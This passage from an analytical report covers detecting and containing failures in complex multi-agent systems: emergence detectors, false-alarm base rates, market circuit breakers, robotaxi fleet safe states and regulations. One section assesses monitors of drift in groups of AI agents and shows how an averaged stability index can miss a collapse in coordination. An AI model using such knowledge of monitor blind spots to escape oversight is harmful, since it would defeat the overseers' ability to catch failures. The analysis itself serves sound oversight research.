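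O'Toole's doctoral thesis, *Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems* (2016), tested DETect on simulated flocks, pedestrians and traffic. DETect detected the start of emergent behaviour in all three, but the end only for pedestrians and traffic. Chen and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a detection also had to come at about the right time. They compared DETect with their own method, which adds regional monitors and neural networks. The F1 scores below combine the share of changes detected with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

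| Simulation | Agents | DETect | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock of birds | 150 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrians | 382 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Manhattan traffic | 2,522 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The newer method was much better for pedestrians but only slightly better for traffic, the only simulation that used real-world records. A score of 0.39 could mean, for example, that the monitor misses six changes in ten and six in ten of its alarms are false. Chen and colleagues knew of no benchmark based purely on real data, so it is unclear how either method would perform on real roads.

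Fraser, Szabo and Hunjet (2017) proposed measuring how strongly changes in a single agent's state resemble its earlier changes. This signal is simpler and may need no messages between neighbours. They studied it in simulated swarms with unreliable radio links, where a method that depends on neighbours' reports could work poorly.

### Why most alarms may be false

Harmful emergent behaviour is usually rare, so even an accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a fleet once a minute, and trouble begins in one minute out of 10,000, or about once a week. The monitor detects 99% of these onsets and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal minutes. Over a million minutes, it would detect 99 of the 100 onsets and give 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

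| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble begins | 99 | 1 |
| Normal operation | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are true. The supervisor receives about 14 false alarms a day and one true alarm a week, and may reasonably start to ignore them all.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, since the monitor already misses only one onset in 100. If it gave a false alarm in only one normal minute out of 10,000, about half of its alarms would be true. The company could achieve this by waiting for alarms in two successive minutes if false alarms were independent, because 1% of 1% is one in 10,000. But they seldom are, since something like a snowstorm may make traffic look abnormal for hours. Waiting for a second alarm would also delay every true one by a minute.

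A market measure called VPIN shows how a threshold can seem stricter than it is. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* presents it as an indicator of short-term volatility. The calculation divides trading into *n* blocks of equal volume *V* and averages the imbalance between buying (*B*) and selling (*S*):

VPIN = Σ |*B*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ| / (*nV*).

VPIN measures the imbalance between buying and selling across blocks of trades. It is 0 when the two balance in every block and 1 when every block contains only buying or only selling. One of its proposers said that it had reached historic levels an hour or more before the Flash Crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that it peaked only after the crash.

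VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, and the high ones come in clusters. If they were spread evenly, a level that only 1% of readings exceed would trigger an alarm every other day. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) calculated that one version of VPIN crossed this level on 3.1% of days, or about eight times a year. Just before the crash, it stood at a level it had exceeded on 49 earlier days. VPIN's proposers had suggested, as an example, that regulators halt trading whenever it passed its 90% level, which would have meant a halt on about one day in six.

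VPIN's proposers reply that it stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash, but Andersen and Bondarenko could not reproduce this. More seriously, they found that VPIN did not improve forecasts of volatility once they accounted for current volatility and trading volume. If they are right, VPIN mostly indicates that a market is already turbulent, which traders can see without VPIN.

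A good monitor must detect real changes as well as avoid false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested methods for detecting changes in the data a machine-learning system receives. One method, based on a standard statistical comparison of old and new data, gave few false alarms and correctly flagged up to 90% of the days with a change. Another gave very few false alarms but, with its default settings, detected almost none of the changes.

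### Drift in groups of AI agents

Researchers use the word "drift" for a gradual change in how AI agents behave, and several papers from 2026 propose ways to measure it. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index:

ASI = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*.

The index has four terms, each an average between 0 and 1. They cover the consistency of responses, the use of tools, coordination between agents, and behavioural limits such as the rate of new errors. One coordination measure is the mutual information between agents and types of task, which falls when specialists start doing each other's work. The index is calculated over windows of 50 interactions, and a value below 0.75 in three successive windows triggers an alarm.

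An average like this can hide a failure of interaction. If coordination collapses completely (*I* = 0) while the other three terms stay perfect, the index is exactly 0.75 and no alarm sounds. A separate threshold for each term would avoid this but would cause more false alarms.

Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows and used the simulation to set the correct answers. Tasks succeeded 87% of the time in stable groups and 51% in drifting ones, but these figures reflect the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence about working agents. Some results are also partly circular. Rath reports that drifting groups needed more human intervention, but the rate of intervention is one of the index's 12 measures.

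*Recursive Governance* (2026) reports that another monitor passed all ten normal agents and flagged all seven drifting ones. This was also a simulation, and the researchers had introduced the drift themselves. The test was easy because the drifting agents exceeded the alarm threshold by at least a factor of three. Under a different way of estimating normal variation, three of the normal agents would have triggered a warning.

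*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) provides better evidence, since it used real sets of questions. Its monitor tracks a group of language models that answer questions together, comparing how each model's right and wrong answers are distributed in two periods. Random variation alone produced a difference of 0.033. When a model's behaviour had changed for a fifth of the later period, the difference was 0.074. When it had changed for only a tenth, the difference was 0.036, which is almost impossible to distinguish from chance. The method also needs questions with known answers, and an agent doing new work for a company may have few of those.

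These monitors mostly check whether individual agents have changed. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) measures drift in the whole group. Between 2 and 32 agents repeatedly chose a name for the same object, with no reward for any particular choice. The researchers also asked each agent for its choice separately, without passing the answer to the others, so that measuring the drift did not add to it. This precaution is useful for any monitor that questions agents, because an answer in the shared record could influence what the group does next.

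*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines an agent's drift as the difference in meaning between its successive answers. Low drift may mean that the agents have converged on the correct answer, or that they have spread the same mistake among themselves. A monitor needs outside evidence, such as the original document, to tell which has happened.

### What separate owners do not share

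Many of these methods need data that the owners of constituent systems treat as secret, such as how often robotaxis request help. Separate companies may also keep their AI agents' logs private to protect customers and commercial secrets.

Missing data can make a dangerous situation look normal to every operator. Suppose two robotaxi companies each have eight cars waiting on Mill Street, where a queue of more than 15 cars blocks the fire station. Each company's monitor shows only its own eight cars, which would be harmless alone, so neither company can see that the full queue of 16 is blocking the station.

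Summary data may also hide the problem. If two controllers make a server's load swing equally far above and below its target every two minutes, the hourly average will be on target, and a monitor that receives only that average cannot detect the oscillation. Companies often prefer to share averages because they reveal less.

*On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) proposes a method in which a neural network learns each system's normal behaviour and scores how far the system departs from it. The monitor combines these scores and applies CUSUM to the result. In principle, each owner could calculate its own score and keep the underlying data private.

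Combining scores from many systems can reveal changes too small to notice in any one of them. Suppose the scores of 100 systems all shift by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction. No single system looks unusual, but if their ordinary variations are independent, the average varies only a tenth as much as each score does. The average has therefore moved by three of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

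However, combined scores would not help on Mill Street. Eight waiting cars are normal for each company, so both would report a score near zero, and their sum would give no warning.

A camera at the junction would count all 16 cars without needing either company's data. Sensors can monitor a shared road or an electricity grid in the same way, if somebody knows what to look for and where to put them. They can't monitor messages between two companies' AI agents. To follow a task from one company to the other, a monitor would need both companies' logs, with synchronised timestamps and a common label for the task.

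## Limiting the damage and keeping people in control

An alarm is useful only if someone can still act on it. Operators can stop everything for a while, slow the machines down, keep staff in reserve, or decide in advance who may give orders. Each measure restores only some of the five conditions of local control, and some of the measures cause new problems when many machines use them at once.

### Automatic market halts

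Automatic halts mainly give people time to decide. They are the best-tested measure, because US exchanges have had market-wide halts since 1988, the year after the Black Monday crash. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the current thresholds, which are measured by the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
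|---|---|---|
| 7% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

After the Flash Crash of 2010, the exchanges added "limit up/limit down" rules for individual securities. For most of the day, shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The limit for most other shares is 10%, and very cheap shares have wider limits. If orders stay at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

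A halt also stops people who have good reasons to trade. An investor who needs cash, or who has just learned something important, has to keep their shares until trading resumes.

### Halts that caused trouble

On the morning of 24 August 2015, fears about the Chinese economy sent US share prices down sharply. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds. These funds trade like shares, and their prices normally stay close to the value of what they own. Without prices for many of the underlying shares, traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and fund prices plunged.

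This set off 1,278 trading halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 funds and similar products, an average of more than three each. A safeguard on one set of securities had therefore helped trigger the safeguards on another. One reason funds were halted repeatedly was that five minutes was sometimes too short for prices to settle, according to a speaker quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

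Missing share prices do not fully explain the volatility, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. Compliance Week (2016) reported that the exchanges' different procedures made matters worse. The law firm Katten noted that the regulator's staff had examined this lack of uniformity. The exchanges later worked to align their trading halts.

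China's market-wide halt failed faster. It took effect in January 2016 with a threshold of 5%, stopped trading on two of its first four days, and was withdrawn soon afterwards. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, thought the threshold was too tight for such a volatile market. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution, a fall of at least 5% happens about once in 3.5 million days when the standard deviation is 1%, but about once in 44 days when it is 2.5%. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, but a threshold that stops trading only in emergencies in one market can clearly stop it routinely in a more volatile one.

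Chen and three co-authors also modelled a "magnet effect", in which an approaching halt speeds up the fall. Investors know they won't be able to sell during a halt, so some sell early, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell early too. The researchers found that volatility in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 rose faster and faster as the market neared a threshold. This fits the model but does not prove it, because a market that has already fallen nearly 7% is usually reacting to serious news, which would raise volatility even without a halt.

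### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide halt had stopped US trading only once, in 1997, before the COVID-19 pandemic triggered it four times in ten days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time the index reached −7% | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges found that, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. It also found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Both bodies represent exchanges, which have an interest in defending their own safeguards.

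Chen saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold, and thinks it would probably have coped without the halts. The index closed below the 7% level on three of the four days, but it never fell 13%. The four days are good evidence that a well-coordinated halt can be orderly, but much weaker evidence that it prevents a crash, because nobody can observe the same days without halts.

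Coordination probably explains part of the difference from 2015. In March 2020 all share trading stopped together and restarted through auctions, which collect orders and match them at a single price. In 2015 hundreds of securities stopped and restarted separately while traders were trying to use the prices of some to work out the prices of others.

Even in 2020, the linked markets for shares and E-mini futures had different limits. The futures could fall no more than 5% overnight, and they reached that limit before three of the four halts, so traders could not use the futures price to judge how much further shares might drop. The futures exchange has since widened the overnight limit to 7%. After a 15-minute halt, it also now reopens futures trading five minutes before share trading resumes, so that share traders have a recent price to go by.

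### Rate limits and looser coupling

A rate limit slows a process without stopping it. Like a halt, it gives people more time, and it can also make their actions effective again. For example, if repeated requests overload a database as soon as an engineer repairs it, limiting those requests can keep it running.

In the earlier retry example, three programs together turned one request into 27 calls to a failing database. If each program instead limits its retries to 10% of its normal traffic, the load can grow by a factor of at most 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, an increase of about 33%. However, some requests will fail that would have succeeded with another attempt.

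A limit on each sender is not enough if several senders share a bottleneck, as on Mill Street, or if AI agents can start further agents. In either case, the limit has to cover the whole group.

Engineers can also loosen the coupling by adding space or time between the parts. If drivers follow two seconds apart, a lane carries up to 1,800 cars an hour. At three seconds, each driver has more time to brake gently and a small slowdown is less likely to grow into a jam, but the lane carries only 1,200. Operators are often tempted to use up this slack because it looks wasteful on days without an accident.

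### Diverse software

Running different software on different machines limits how many of them a single defect can stop. Some machines keep working, so the people in charge have fewer stranded ones to deal with, but this does not help anyone see or understand the failure.

Suppose a fleet runs a single program that has a 1% chance of stopping every car on a given day. If the company instead runs two programs, each on half the fleet and each with an independent 1% chance of stopping its half, the chance of the whole fleet stopping falls to 0.01%. But the chance of at least half the fleet stopping nearly doubles, to 1.99%, and the average number of stopped cars is unchanged. Running two programs is therefore worthwhile when one large stoppage does much more harm than two half as large, as is likely when a city has a fixed number of crews to clear the roads.

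The two programs may also share defects, for example because both teams misunderstood the same traffic rule. If a fifth of each program's failures also affected the other, the chance of a total stoppage would be about 0.2%, twenty times what it would be if the programs failed independently. The company also has to maintain both programs and test how they interact.

A cheaper form of diversity is to install each update on a small part of the fleet first. If 5% of the cars run the new version for a week, a defect that appears in ordinary driving will stop only those cars. But one that appears only on 29 February or in a blackout will probably go unnoticed until every car has the update.

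### Staffing for peaks and triage

Extra staff give operators back the time to decide, but staffing for the worst hour is expensive. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars, each request takes a remote agent 30 seconds. When cars drive for ten minutes between requests, about 48 agents are busy at once. If an emergency cuts this to two minutes, the company needs at least 200 agents to keep the queue from growing. It would have to pay about 150 people to be idle on an ordinary day, or find a way to call them in within minutes.

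Sharing staff among cities reduces the cost but makes service in each city depend on demand in the others. Suppose ten cities each need ten agents on average, with random (Poisson) variation, and the company wants enough staff to cover two standard deviations above the average. Separate teams would need 17 agents each, or 170 in total, while one shared team would need only 120. But if an earthquake raises one city's demand to 100 agents, total demand reaches 190 and cars in all ten cities wait. Reserving a few agents for each city would limit how far the delays spread but would give up some of the savings.

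Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors in March 2026 that it had created a triage-type system and given its hotline staff more training, according to SFCTA. In the illustration with five minutes between requests, 70 agents fall behind and the average car waits about 99 seconds for help to start. If one request in ten is urgent and goes to the front, those cars get help almost at once, and the others wait about 11 seconds longer.

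The gain is large and the drawback small, but the company has to know which requests are urgent. A car at a dark junction may not detect that an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it. The firefighters and dispatchers who do know have to reach the company by phone, so triage depends on somebody answering the hotline. Triage also stops working when there are more urgent requests than the agents can handle, as there might be after an earthquake.

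### A safe state for the whole fleet

For a single driverless car, stopping is usually a reasonable response to trouble. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the "minimal risk condition" as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The state also requires manufacturers to explain how a car will move away from traffic lanes where practicable, but both provisions concern one vehicle at a time.

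The danger grows quickly with the number of stopped cars. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, each stopped car blocks one of them, and an ambulance has to pass through 20. The ambulance's route is clear 98% of the time if one car has stopped at a random junction, but only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) if 100 cars have stopped at different random junctions. The ambulance can often take a detour, but other drivers will be looking for detours too.

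The Wuhan stoppage also endangered the passengers. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, reports that cars stopped on main roads and overpasses, emergency calls failed in some of them, and there were rear-end collisions. An industry source quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) thought the cars had probably stopped because of a built-in safety check. If so, the result was unsafe even though every car may have entered its own safe state correctly.

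A fleet therefore needs a safe state of its own, with limits on how many cars may be stopped in traffic at once, and where. One design would have a car that loses contact use its own sensors to drive to the nearest legal parking place, avoiding streets that fire engines need. Each car would have to store these instructions, since it might need them when the central system had failed. The company could assign each area's cars to different parking places in advance so that they don't all head for the same ones.

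This design lets a car with a possible fault drive a little further, which may be worse than stopping if the fault is in its brakes or sensors. It also fails if the fault disables the driving software. The remaining protections would then be different software in part of the fleet, a smaller fleet, or enough crews to remove the cars.

Systems also need a plan for leaving a safe state, as the lease collapse at AWS showed. A fleet could restart a few cars at a time, much as exchanges reopen through auctions instead of releasing every waiting order at once.

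### Who may stop what

California's new rules give police officers and firefighters more power over driverless cars at the scene of an emergency. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The details are in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

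| Duty of the company | What it gives first responders | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an emergency phone line, and calls made through the car, within 30 seconds | Time | The deadline is for answering, not for moving the car |
| Have remote staff who can immobilise the car, move it as directed or let an official move it | Effective action | Needs a working connection and a free member of staff |
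| Tell the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | Authority over many cars at once | The deadline is for sending the order, not for clearing the area |
| Let police and firefighters use the override system, if the car has one | Effective action without waiting for the company | Responders need training, which the company must provide |

The two-minute rule could cause a jam. A company could obey it by sending out all its taxis at once, which is what blocked the fire station in the Mill Street example. Officials could reduce the risk by specifying an exit route, or by telling cars already parked safely to stay where they are.

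The state has also given its regulator milder penalties. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the Department of Motor Vehicles could previously only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from the robotaxi company Cruise blocked emergency responders in 2023, officials thought either step too drastic and persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The department can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a person in each car. Its November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving was a restriction of this kind and left the rest of the service running.

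Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice has no set penalty. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman said that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that the important question is what happens after the notice.

### Five patterns of human control

An organisation also has to decide how its own staff will exercise authority. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns, each making different demands on people.

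| Pattern | What people need | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One person controls the machine in real time | Awareness of the current situation | A soldier flies a small reconnaissance drone | The radio link breaks or events move too fast |
| 2. Several people share real-time control | A shared picture, built through communication | A pilot, sensor operator and others run a Reaper drone | Team members do not exchange what they know |
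| 3. A person gives precise instructions beforehand | The ability to anticipate what the machine will meet | A Harpy munition searches up to two hours for a particular type of radar | Something unexpected happens |
| 4. A person sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Anticipation, and an understanding of how the machine will pursue the goal | A fictional drone hunts a person from a photograph | The person cannot predict the machine's choices |
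| 5. People and machines work as a team | Justified trust, which grows with experience | Soldiers and robots search a house together | The machine cannot coordinate like a teammate |

van Diggelen and colleagues advise using a higher-numbered pattern only for a compelling reason, because it needs more complex technology and makes responsibility harder to assign. Four things push designers towards the higher patterns: a fast pace, a need for radio silence, poor communications and a large number of machines. However, the higher patterns are also harder to use safely when the situation is unpredictable.

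In a large emergency such as a blackout or an earthquake, one person cannot direct hundreds of cars in real time, so the company has to rely on instructions or goals that it set beforehand, just when they are least likely to fit. To deal with this problem, the Harpy's designers limited its search to two hours and did not intend it for unpredictable places such as cities. A robotaxi company could similarly let its standing instructions expire when conditions change, and the cars would then head for a place to park.

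The patterns help identify what a proposed arrangement demands of people, but the paper supports them with examples rather than trials. It does not show how many machines a person can handle under each pattern, or how performance declines as requests accumulate. It also treats a group of robots as one system, so it does not cover machines that belong to different owners. The judgement that machines cannot yet be true teammates may be out of date because AI agents have improved greatly, but greater ability alone does not justify a commander's trust.

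### The Australian Army framework

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, deals more directly with growing numbers. It concerns "hyper-teaming", which combines swarms of similar drones with mixed teams of people, aircraft and ground robots. It asks commanders to settle five matters:

- **Agency.** Is the swarm a collection of members with their own tasks, or does it act as a single unit?
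- **Goals.** What should each member and the whole team achieve, by when, and how will anyone know that they have succeeded?
- **Information.** Which information is critical to safety, and who or what will check it in time?
- **Communication.** Who needs to talk to whom, and in what form?
- **Interdependencies.** Where does one member's failure stop others from doing their work?

If ten drones each map one part of an area and one crashes, its part of the map is missing. If the swarm acts as a unit, the other nine can divide the missing part among themselves, but the commander then no longer knows exactly where each drone will go.

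Deadlines matter because old information can mislead. If one drone reports after 10 minutes and another after 30, the combined picture may show a situation that never existed. Human checks are a further difficulty, according to the framework, because they take time and a delay of even a few minutes can disrupt an operation.

Its advice becomes harder to follow as a team grows. A team of 50 people and machines has 1,225 pairs, so a commander who tries to map every dependency will need to use software or group the members. Clear individual goals also do not guarantee a good collective result, as the overspending service agents showed.

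The framework applies its questions to hyper-teaming on paper and reports no field test. It also excludes trust and ethics, although trust strongly affects whether an overloaded operator checks a machine's advice. The DARPA exercise, in which one commander ran about 100 robots, is closer to a test under a heavy workload, but it did not compare different forms of control. A direct test would assign different forms of control to similar crews, then add machines and break communication links until decisions came too late, and record which form failed first.

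### Incident data

When nobody owns the whole system, the organisation that could prevent a failure may not be the one it harms. Reid and colleagues therefore identify who could act on each risk from interacting AI agents. As control becomes more dispersed, managing these risks depends less on the company that runs the agents and more on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. For some risks, they find that no existing organisation is in a position to act.

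Shared incident data helps regulators observe and understand the whole system. California officials used to learn of immobilised robotaxis only through social media and the news. According to the California State Assembly, companies must now report how long each car was immobilised, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time.

However, the definition covers only a car that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. Most of Waymo's stoppages during the San Francisco blackout would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The question about several cars also covers only one manufacturer's vehicles, so no single report would describe a jam between two companies' fleets. Officials could detect such a jam by comparing the reports, but only if both companies recorded accurate times and places.

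### Joint exercises

Competitors can rehearse for emergencies together, as US exchanges do. US market data services test the market-wide halt four times a year, and at the time of the 2021 report each exchange had to join at least two of the tests. Preparations for a test in June 2019 revealed that exchanges planned to reopen in different ways on the day after a 20% fall, and that one data service would have rejected some official closing prices during such a halt. The exchanges fixed both problems. A rule change filed with the SEC in 2022 requires an exchange to take part in every industry-wide test and to report jointly with the others on every real halt.

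Robotaxi companies have weaker duties. In California, a company's safety case must describe how it tests its plans for incidents, for example through simulations or tabletop exercises, but the company could run these tests with only its own staff. San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies to develop shared emergency procedures with SFCTA, using a federal grant. This may produce useful plans, but Waymo and the agencies could neglect a request more easily than a legal duty.

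### Limits on fleet growth

A company can also overload a city by adding cars. In California, it needs approval before it expands to a new area or type of road, changes its hours, introduces a new model or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. This list does not include adding cars, although the regulator can reduce the size of a fleet after a problem appears.

A limit based on emergency capacity would take effect earlier. The largest fleet that remote agents can serve without a growing queue is the number of agents multiplied by the number of cars each can handle (the fan-out). If 70 agents spend half a minute on each request, they can serve 1,470 cars on an ordinary day, when each car drives for ten minutes between requests, but only 350 in an emergency, when each drives for two. A regulator who considered only ordinary days would approve a fleet about four times larger than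 the agents could serve in an emergency.

A fixed cap of 350 cars would deprive passengers of a service that works well almost all the time. Regulators could instead allow a larger fleet if the company proves in an exercise that it can withdraw cars before a queue forms. Either approach requires an estimate of how often cars need help in bad conditions, and companies now keep that figure confidential.

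### China's halt on new permits

China limited growth much more bluntly. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported that regulators stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle licences nationwide after the Wuhan stoppage. This kept the problem from growing while officials reviewed the industry, but it also held back companies whose cars had not failed, and it gave passengers and police no new way to deal with a stopped car.

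*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported the end of the freeze on 23 July 2026, and *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) described a new test licence in Shenzhen for the company Momenta as part of a gradual resumption. In late October, the robotaxi maker Xpeng received permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, one step short of full commercial approval, according to *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026). A Volkswagen joint venture received a licence to test a less autonomous system in Hefei.

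Apollo Go had returned to three districts of Wuhan by 3 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily described this as a small trial on simpler suburban roads, with long waits for a car in one district. Starting small limits the damage if the fault returns. But as of early September, Baidu had not published the cause of the stoppage or the changes it had made, so other companies could not check whether their own fleets had the same weakness.
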